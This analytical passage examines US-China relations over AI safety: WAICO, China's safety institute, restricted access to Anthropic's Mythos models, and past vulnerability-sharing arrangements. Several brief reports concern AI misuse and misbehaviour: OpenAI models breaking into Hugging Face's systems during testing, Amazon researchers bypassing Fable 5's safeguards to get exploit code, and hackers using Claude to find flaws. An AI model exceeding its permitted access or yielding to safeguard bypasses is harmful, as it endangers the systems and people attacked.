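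Western observers disagree about the value of WAICO. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a private discussion at which speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a clear commitment and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. DW counted ten African members, which is about a third of the founding group but a small share of the continent's countries.

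### Would China have built them anyway?

CnAISDA could be seen as China's response to being left out of the network. The network met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China's counterpart appeared less than three months later, ready to meet foreign institutes.

But CnAISDA's history started earlier. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic risks back to the late 2010s. Some of the country's leading AI experts began to want an institute of their own in late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs and no network yet existed from which China could be excluded. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* found, before CnAISDA existed, that several Chinese organisations were already doing similar work. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, which may help explain why it took so long to set up.

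The delay might have been one cause of the exclusion, though nobody has settled the question in public. DigiChina concludes that China was kept out of the network's formal work at least partly because it had no institute. It also reports that observers privately guessed at other reasons, such as that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

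China would probably have created some counterpart to foreign institutes even without the network. Exclusion may have made it more eager to have a body that could deal with them, but there were also domestic reasons for the design. A coalition spared the government from choosing among competing institutions, and a body that tested models might have burdened Chinese developers when Beijing wanted faster growth. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

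The timing of WAICO partly weakens the case that it was a reaction to exclusion. In December 2025, five months after Li proposed WAICO, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. Xiao reports that some people in Washington nevertheless see WAICO as China's response to that group. China had also supported talks on an international AI institution in its 2023 initiative, although it wanted them held within the United Nations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

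Older Western-led groups may still have influenced the plan. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to such groups. China had wanted a leading part in AI governance since at least 2017, and exclusive Western groups gave it a good argument for recruiting countries that felt left out. But if withheld safety findings had been the main grievance, China would have had an obvious reason to give WAICO a channel for sharing such findings.

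The best evidence on motives comes from interviews by Singer and colleagues, who concluded that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, even though the experts who built it seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. But the researchers were studying how one organisation came about, and did not measure whether being outside the allied network had changed Chinese officials' view of American intentions, which is what matters in the Bayesian model.

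### Countries in neither camp

Many governments want help using AI more than access to secret test results. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and invited all 193 member states. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and civil society, put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

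That ranking covers governments of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to what excluded states think, but it does fit their circumstances. A UN scientific panel reported to the meeting that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. A government with no large computers and few AI engineers may not be able to do much with a technical report on an unreleased model, though it could act on a plain warning to update its hospitals' software.

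Some of these countries also want a say in the rules. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants thought Geneva was the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the debate too abstract. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Guterres made the same complaint in Shanghai that July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His objection applies to an agreement between Washington and Beijing as much as to one among American allies.

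In September Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) took this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan was defending its access to products and did not ask to see what American or British testers had found in them.

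Other governments have avoided choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Brazil took part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country a month before WAICO's founding. Belonging to several groups is a sensible hedge for such governments, because any one group might later cut off something they need. Even after joining Pax Silica, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

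China's open models appeal to these countries partly because they are hard to take back. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it and adapt it to local languages. Participants in the same discussion said China had done more to build other countries' abilities through open models than through its diplomatic promises.

During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the company had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reported. A cyber agency that lacks CAISI's access to models with weakened safeguards could easily have the same problem.

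Schaefer thinks this generosity is strategic, since countries that build on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese technology. Those countries also can't be sure that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models openly, because rising training costs give the companies a reason to keep them closed, and Chinese regulators may tighten the rules on releases. Open models also help attackers, and a government can't learn anything from them about the dangers of the closed American models that its rivals or criminals might be using.

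### Chips, copying and safety findings

Chinese anger over chips and over accusations of copying is much easier to document than resentment of closed safety channels. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) devotes several pages to American rules for selling chips and calls the issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the two countries' talks about AI. Chip sales are easier to check than safety sharing because a Chinese company knows whether its order has arrived, while Chinese officials cannot see whether Britain received a warning first.

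Rules from January 2026 require certain chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The Fudan article reports that the requirement increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Chinese buyers would have to trust the people who had handled the chips, even if the US government described the testing as a security check.

Accusations of copying cause a different kind of resentment, because they suggest that Chinese companies stole their progress. According to Xiao, China's commerce ministry responded to the threat of sanctions by accusing the United States of double standards and AI hegemonism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, has also led the American side in talks with China about AI, so Chinese officials can't treat these disputes as entirely separate from safety.

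The grievances differ in how much an ally's decision to share safety findings could do about them:

| Grievance | Who has raised it | Would sharing safety findings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Li Qiang and Fudan University | No, because Chinese companies would still lack the chips |
| Accusations of copying | China's commerce ministry | Very little, because the accusations would remain |
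| Rules and assessments that the United States designs alone | Cai Cuihong | Partly, if Chinese experts also help choose the methods |
| Control of AI by a few countries | Xi Jinping, António Guterres and Cai | Only if other countries receive findings too |
| Too little contact about incidents and vulnerabilities | Xiao and Cai | Yes, directly |

The model in the previous section started from a 0.40 estimate that the allies mainly seek advantage. Chinese officials and scholars complain much more often about chip controls and accusations of theft than about the safety institutes' network, so the controls and accusations have probably raised China's actual estimate more than the network has. If so, admitting China to the network would leave most of its suspicion in place.

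## The restricted Mythos models and China's reaction

Chinese officials seldom mention safety findings, but they have said more about one American model that China can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, to about 50 organisations and turned down a Chinese request for access. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether exclusion makes a rival more suspicious. The test is imperfect because China was denied a product more than test results, and because a company, rather than a government, first decided to exclude it.

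### A selective release and a sudden ban

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and offered it only through a programme for repairing important software before attackers get similarly powerful tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

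American agencies also wanted Mythos, and in April the White House was negotiating their access to it, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies already used Anthropic. By mid-May the Pentagon itself was using Mythos to find and repair flaws across the government, as Babu reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

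China had little reason to expect an invitation. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security. In the belief model, such a predictable exclusion should raise suspicion only slightly.

In April, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos. The company refused. The White House National Security Council was alarmed by the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report from May. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

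The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial conversation that often helps prepare for formal talks, so it was a natural place for a government to ask for something it didn't want to request openly. But the request is poor evidence of what China intended, because a government would have asked for Mythos whether it wanted to protect its own hospitals or break into American ones. Given the alarm in Washington, American officials may have read too much into the request.

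On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later it released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first export control to target specific AI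 models, as Chow noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the US government was keeping from Chinese users a capability that a Chinese model already had.

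China may have figured in the decision more directly. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

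Americans got the models back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though Anthropic still prohibited its use from within China. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed the other partners. In September the company withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's testers as well.

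Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the ban in July as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). The ban treated a British hospital and a Chinese ministry alike, so a Chinese official could not have learned much from the ban itself about American intentions towards China.

### What the insiders received

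The partners' main benefit was being able to run the model on their own software. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws after a month, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. No report could have given an outsider the same benefit. A Chinese bank with access could have searched its own programs, which an American partner would have had no reason to inspect.

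Anthropic and its partners also learned of flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. That left about 1,280 serious flaws that Anthropic knew of without a known repair. Some of these lacked independent confirmation, and the company thought it was undercounting repairs.

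Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and maintainers had repaired 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The American security expert Bruce Schneier found this odd, and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic explained that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that many are overworked volunteers. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

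Chinese officials had more reason than Schneier to be uneasy. Chinese institutions also use open-source software, and Anthropic, an American company with customers in the intelligence agencies, knew hundreds of ways to break into it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave those agencies unrepaired flaws to use for spying. But outsiders could not verify this, and Anthropic could hardly publish the list of flaws to prove its good faith.

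At first, partners could not freely share what they found, because they had asked for confidentiality terms in their agreements. Anthropic relaxed those terms in May, allowing partners to share their findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. Babu's list of recipients is not limited to American or allied ones, so a partner could perhaps have warned a Chinese bank, though there is no public sign that any did.

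Test results were the least exclusive benefit, because AISI had published its own in April, making them available to Chinese officials and the British public at the same time. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI warned that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones, partly because the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

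The US government will probably receive much more than that in future. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant ways to bypass those safeguards, and its misuse reports before publication. Those promises are much closer to a closed channel for safety findings than Glasswing was.

### Whether the repairs reached Chinese users

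Many repairs were available in China as soon as they were available anywhere. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, which anyone can install. It had found less than a tenth as many in version 148 with an older model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. That repair is public too.

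A public fix protects only the people who install it, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many users in China or other countries did. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took maintainers about two weeks on average to fix, and device makers and hospitals then needed time to install the new version. Chinese and American hospitals would have waited for the same updates to widely used software, although a partner that already knew of a flaw could have taken precautions in the meantime.

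Software made in China got far less help, because Glasswing partners mostly examined their own products. Its weaknesses became obvious in September, when a few Californian programmers announced that they had used AI to create a "worm", a self-spreading program. The worm could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) does not identify the AI model. Xie Zongbo, a 42-year-old AFP interviewed in Shanghai, thought the discovery might be good if it led to a fix.

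Anthropic also struggled to keep Claude out of China. In September it reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for software flaws and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. It said two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The company's restrictions therefore shut out Chinese users who followed them, such as hospitals, but did not always stop hackers.

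### Reactions in China

Chinese researchers followed the April announcement closely even though Claude was officially unavailable to them, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of early responses. At a cybersecurity conference in Beijing on June 24, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, as Shen reported in *Mutually assured disruption* (2026).

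Zhou complained that American organisations could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses while the Chinese could not even get a glimpse of the model. He thought the United States had been "astute" to create Glasswing, and he wanted China to have an equivalent to Mythos so that each side could deter the other, as nuclear powers do.

He also had a commercial interest, because 360 unveiled two models that same week for defending against attacks and exploiting flaws, which it presented as counterparts to Mythos. AInauten's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic’s export ban drags on* treats much of this as launch publicity. It also notes that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, launched a rival product during the ban and claimed it was comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Japan is an American ally, so wanting to replace an unavailable American product is not a sign of hostility.

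Chinese scholars focused on the June ban. Three days after it, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) discussed it alongside a policy essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the day before the ban. On June 26 the state newspaper China Daily published *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu compared the ban to Cold War tactics and wrote about outdated export controls and foreigners in general losing access.

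The first detailed report of what Chinese officials thought in private came on August 4, in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). People familiar with the matter said that officials in Beijing feared the United States could use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons against China. The officials also asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They were drawing up possible responses in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies, such as putting American ones on a restricted list, but planned no immediate action. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasted this anxiety with China's public message that AI should be open and cheap.

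Yuyuantantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster's network and often signals official thinking, took a harder line on August 30. It accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set conditions for talks with the United States. Washington would first have to prove that American AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two countries would also have to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from mere competition. The account argued that the American idea of "control" would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, Bloomberg reported.

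The most senior person to speak publicly was Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In a September article for the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He warned that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in bulk and carry out complex attacks, and that this threatened China's critical infrastructure. Martin noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

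Hacking was only one of six risks in Chen's article. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Communist Party's ideology. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", but did not discuss China's own cyberattacks. Chen thought hacking models were dangerous enough to name in public about ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump in the United States. However, the article doesn't show how afraid he was, because his agency conducts espionage and benefits when leaders take foreign threats seriously.

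### China's limits on its own models

China has also considered restricting access to its own leading AI models. By early July, officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss this, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft as Beijing Mirrors US* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. The talks also covered using the national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April, regulators had stopped Meta from completing its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up.

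These steps had different purposes. Limiting access to a powerful model could prevent attacks, but punishing leaks and blocking the foreign takeover of Manus mainly protect an industry. Chinese officials would have had little reason to stop the takeover if they had worried only about hacking.

Chinese regulators may soon have to decide what to do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted that China would have one before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. On a ChinaTalk podcast, the investor Kevin Xu and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment discussed why China might set up something like Glasswing, but run by the state. Ministries and large state-owned companies would get the model first. American and allied governments would then be excluded, and would not know what Chinese agencies had found in their software.

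China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework the day after Chen's article. It focuses on AI agents and systems with physical bodies, and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is not legally binding, but public-facing AI services in China already have to pass a government security review. Chinese officials therefore seem to regard powerful models as a domestic danger as well as a foreign one.

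### Fear, exclusion or rivalry

China's reaction could have three explanations. Officials may have feared what the model could do, whoever had it. Being left out may have made them more suspicious of the Americans. Or they may have seen Mythos as part of an ongoing competition over technology.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the capability | Alarm about any model this good at hacking, and interest in limits and talks | Chen named models from two companies, and Beijing discussed limiting Chinese models | Chen ranked political rumours first |
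| Suspicion caused by exclusion | Complaints about who has access, and demands to be let in | Zhou's speech, the Singapore request and officials' private questions | The conditions for talks that Bloomberg reported did not include access to Mythos |
| Ordinary rivalry | The same complaints as over chips, and competing products and threats of retaliation | 360's launch, the Manus decision and the planned responses to American sanctions | It does not explain why officials feared an attack on infrastructure |

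The June ban is a useful comparison because it also excluded American allies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, pointed out that British hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. In Nolan's account, these politicians worried about depending on the United States, not about an American cyberattack. Exclusion alone seems to have made them want AI of their own. The fear of attack appeared in China, which had distrusted the United States for years.

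The comparison is inexact because the Europeans had lost a public product they were already using, whereas China had never had Mythos. A French official might also worry about American spying and not tell a journalist. Still, if exclusion were enough to make a government fear attack, some sign of that fear should have appeared in Paris or London.

Chinese officials would probably have worried about Mythos even if they had been offered access, because governments with access, including the American government, were worried too. One American official called the model a "cyber weapon", although he was accusing Anthropic of scaring people to win influence. Another told Axios that the Department of Energy wanted Mythos because it worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid. The Five Eyes cyber agencies, which had some of the best information available, were alarmed enough to issue their public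 warning in June.

The timing of China's alarm does little to show whether the capability or the exclusion caused it. China learned of both on the same day, April 7. Alarm driven by exclusion might have risen in June and eased after July 1, whereas the reports of official anxiety came in August. This is only weak evidence against exclusion as the cause, because access had not returned for China, and an official may have been anxious for months before telling someone who then spoke to a journalist.

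Fear of the capability is also hard to separate from resentment of exclusion, because a hacking model is more frightening to a country that can't use it to find its own weaknesses. Jia Zijian, who runs an AI company in Singapore, told AFP that China would be vulnerable if American capabilities were strong and China had no defences. Giving Chinese defenders access would have reduced that danger, but it would also have given the Ministry of State Security a tool for attacking American hospitals, so Anthropic had a reason to refuse even if it wished China no harm.

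Rivalry best explains how Beijing planned to respond. After Bessent raised the idea of sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had copied American models and argued that the technique was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Chinese officials were drawing up countermeasures that depended on American sanctions, not on whether Anthropic opened Mythos to China.

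Mythos probably became a security issue in Beijing mainly through fear of its capabilities, and exclusion then made the issue worse by leaving Chinese defenders without the best tool. This judgement rests on a handful of public statements and anonymous reports. Nobody has published evidence of how Chinese officials viewed American intentions before April, so how much their suspicion rose can't be measured.

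### Why the talks went ahead

China was still willing to discuss AI with the United States, which suggests that exclusion had not badly damaged its trust. The two governments launched an AI dialogue around the time of Trump's visit to China in May, and in August they were preparing for more talks before Xi's visit to the United States on September 24. According to The Business Times, the same officials who feared Mythos wanted a "win-win" approach to those talks and a fairly warm atmosphere for the visit.

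Fear of a shared danger best explains why China could be both more suspicious of the United States and more eager to talk to it. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told AFP that both countries were developing a more realistic understanding of the risks, which made working together more urgent. His view fits Jervis's argument that states are more likely to cooperate when both would suffer badly without it.

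Rivalry limited what each side was likely to offer. When asked about leading American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. Sun said China worried that "security" might become a tool for restricting its technology. Xi's government also had ordinary diplomatic reasons to keep the visit friendly, so its willingness to talk is only modest evidence of fear.

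The conditions Yuyuantantian set in August were that American companies face the same scrutiny as others and that China help decide which dangers justified restrictions. Both concerned rules, so Anthropic could have admitted a Chinese bank to Glasswing without meeting either.

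## What happened with earlier closed channels

Governments have had only a few years to react to closed channels for AI findings, but much longer to react to similar arrangements for software flaws, satellite tracking, nuclear weapons and influenza. Those older cases offer some evidence of how excluded states respond when the warnings they receive get worse, and when the warnings continue.

### Microsoft's early warnings

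The Microsoft Active Protections Program tells security companies around the world about flaws in Microsoft products shortly before Microsoft releases fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. In 2025 at least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program. They received the information at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

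That July, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the American agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and Beijing denied involvement. Some experts suspected a leak because of the timing. BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told its partners about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempts to exploit them on July 7. Microsoft investigated whether a partner was responsible, but in August it said only that there were "multiple working theories".

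Microsoft had already changed its rules by then. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. Defenders use such code to test their protections, but attackers can adapt it for real attacks. These partners would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. Microsoft has since described the tiers in more detail. Companies under a reporting law get general information six hours before the monthly patches. Other partners can get guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead once they have a good record.

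China's reaction was mild. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington was not familiar with the details and called cybersecurity a "common challenge" for all countries. There is no public sign that Beijing retaliated. One reason may be that Chinese companies got less notice and less detail than before but still heard about every flaw no later than the public. It may also have helped that Microsoft based the limit on a legal duty any country could impose, and that its fear of leaks was plausible. In 2012 it accused a Chinese partner of disclosing a Windows flaw, and in 2021 it suspected two more of leaking flaws in its email servers.

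From at least 2003, Microsoft tried to reassure Beijing by letting the Chinese government inspect its source code for hidden backdoors. It later set up centres in China for these inspections. Nobody has visited the centres since 2019, and Microsoft has closed them.

The comparison with AI is close in one respect, because a report on a model's hacking skill may describe the same kind of flaws. But Microsoft makes the product and can send every customer the fix on the same day. A safety institute that finds a model can attack hospitals often has no single fix to send, so an outsider who misses the warning may stay exposed for much longer.

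### Huawei, Qihoo 360 and China's reporting rules

The law behind Microsoft's decision dates from 2021, after American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had begun. This order of events only partly supports the idea that China kept its discoveries at home because the United States had shut Chinese experts out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China starts work on rules for reporting flaws and stops its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions |
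| May 16, 2019 | The United States restricts exports to Huawei by adding it to the Entity List |
| June 18, 2019 | China publishes draft rules on handling flaws |
| September 2019 | An international forum of incident response teams suspends Huawei |
| June 5, 2020 | The United States adds the security company Qihoo 360 to the Entity List |
| July 2021 | China publishes the final rules, which take effect on September 1 |
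| July 2025 | Microsoft limits what it tells companies under such rules |

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which suspended Huawei, includes governments, companies and researchers from across the world. Members share intelligence about threats, so the suspension could have put many of Huawei's users at risk, as TechNode (2019) pointed out. They included users outside China, because telephone companies in many countries ran Huawei equipment.

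FIRST reluctantly suspended Huawei on legal advice about American export rules. Its director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should work to limit the effect of such rules on incident responders, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. Four days after listing Huawei, the American government issued a temporary licence that allowed software updates and patches for networks already in operation, the law firm Thompson Hine explained. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) replaced that licence with a narrower one. Even with such exemptions, an adviser reading a broad export rule may tell a client to stop sharing warnings that the government never meant to block.

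FIRST's suspension of Huawei can't have been the origin of China's vulnerability disclosure rules. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* dates the first work on them to 2017, and the draft in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) came out three months before the suspension. The draft also came out only a month after Huawei's listing, which left little time for a ministry to write it in response.

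China may have tightened its rules on reporting security flaws because of two events between the 2019 draft and the final version. The United States listed Qihoo 360, and FIRST suspended Huawei, but no official has publicly linked either event to the change. The draft gave companies five days to report certain flaws to the industry ministry and only encouraged independent researchers to send theirs to Chinese databases. The final version cut the companies' deadline to two days and added a ban on giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American hospital system can therefore tell the system's maker but not the hospital or an American cyber agency.

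Chinese leaders also had a motive unrelated to exclusion. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360 called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China" (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). *Sleight of hand*, the paper that recounts this, also traces what happens after a company reports a flaw. The industry ministry passes it to the national emergency response centre, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. China's intelligence services can therefore learn of a flaw before anyone has repaired it, which would be useful to Beijing even if every Western forum had welcomed Chinese members.

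American restrictions seem to have deprived the United States of some warnings before the Chinese law took effect. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) counted the researchers whom five technology companies thanked for reporting flaws, and looked for drops around the dates of China's new rules. It found no drop at Apple or VMware. At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. A statistical model based on earlier months and on reports from other countries predicted about 27 a month after that, but the average was about 11.

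Qihoo 360 accounted for almost all of the fall. Microsoft credited it with 691 reports before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. The United States had listed the company on June 5, and China published a draft law with a reporting duty on July 2, so the two possible causes are hard to separate. But a Chinese law should have affected other Chinese companies at the same time, and Tencent's reports continued for a few more months, while those from Baidu and Alibaba had stopped the year before. Scott and colleagues therefore think the American listing better explains the fall.

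Part of the apparent drop in Chinese reports may be due to missing credits. Reports without a named source rose by about as much as the Chinese ones fell and stayed high for about five months, so Microsoft may have been fixing a backlog of flaws Qihoo had reported without crediting a company under sanctions. Once that rise ended, the total number of reports fell too. The model also used only one comparison series, although its designers recommend at least five. Still, the other side can lose an excluded company's help without any retaliation, because the company's lawyers may tell it to stop.

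On November 24, 2021, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software, to the volunteers who maintain it, as was normal practice. By some estimates, the flaw left a tenth of the world's digital systems vulnerable. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a security partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract.

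The dates only weakly support the idea that Western exclusion caused China's secrecy. There is much stronger evidence that China's secrecy led to Western exclusion, because Microsoft explicitly tied its limits to laws like China's. Each side's precautions then gave the other a reason to take more, which is the spiral Jervis described.

### Collision warnings in space

The United States has warned China about dangers in orbit for more than a decade, while giving its partners better data. The US Department of Defense runs the most advanced system for tracking satellites and debris. The basic catalogue of objects and the collision warnings are free to operators worldwide, according to testimony published by the House Science Committee Democrats.

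The policy was once more restrictive. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite hit a dead Russian one and scattered about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Around 2010, anyone could download basic orbital data, but satellite operators needed a signed agreement to get collision risk assessments or help with launches. The military then gained permission to send a short message to the owner of any satellite about to pass close to another object. Only partners with agreements received more detailed services. The United Arab Emirates became the 11th country to sign up in 2016, and U.S. Space Command later counted 26 nations in the programme, along with universities and international organisations.

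Warnings to China at first took a slow route through the State Department, and often the Chinese foreign ministry, before they reached the people who controlled the satellites. In December 2014 General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, disclosed that China had asked for them to go straight to its operators, as SpaceNews reported. It was the first time Chinese officials had sought such a direct military link, according to Defense News' *China, US Space Relations See Small But Important Step* (2014). So the excluded government wanted the warnings faster and did not reject them as a trick or an insult.

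Hyten later described the exchange of tracking data as "all about flight safety" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sharing Data to Avoid Collisions*. Debris from a satellite breakup can threaten everyone in nearby orbits, so an American warning to China also protects American satellites. China can check such a warning against its own tracking data.

Even so, the two countries argued about warnings that were never sent. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that its military had not calculated a significant risk of collision and would have warned China if it had. Safety institutes could easily have the same argument about an AI model, since they have no agreed threshold for a warning.

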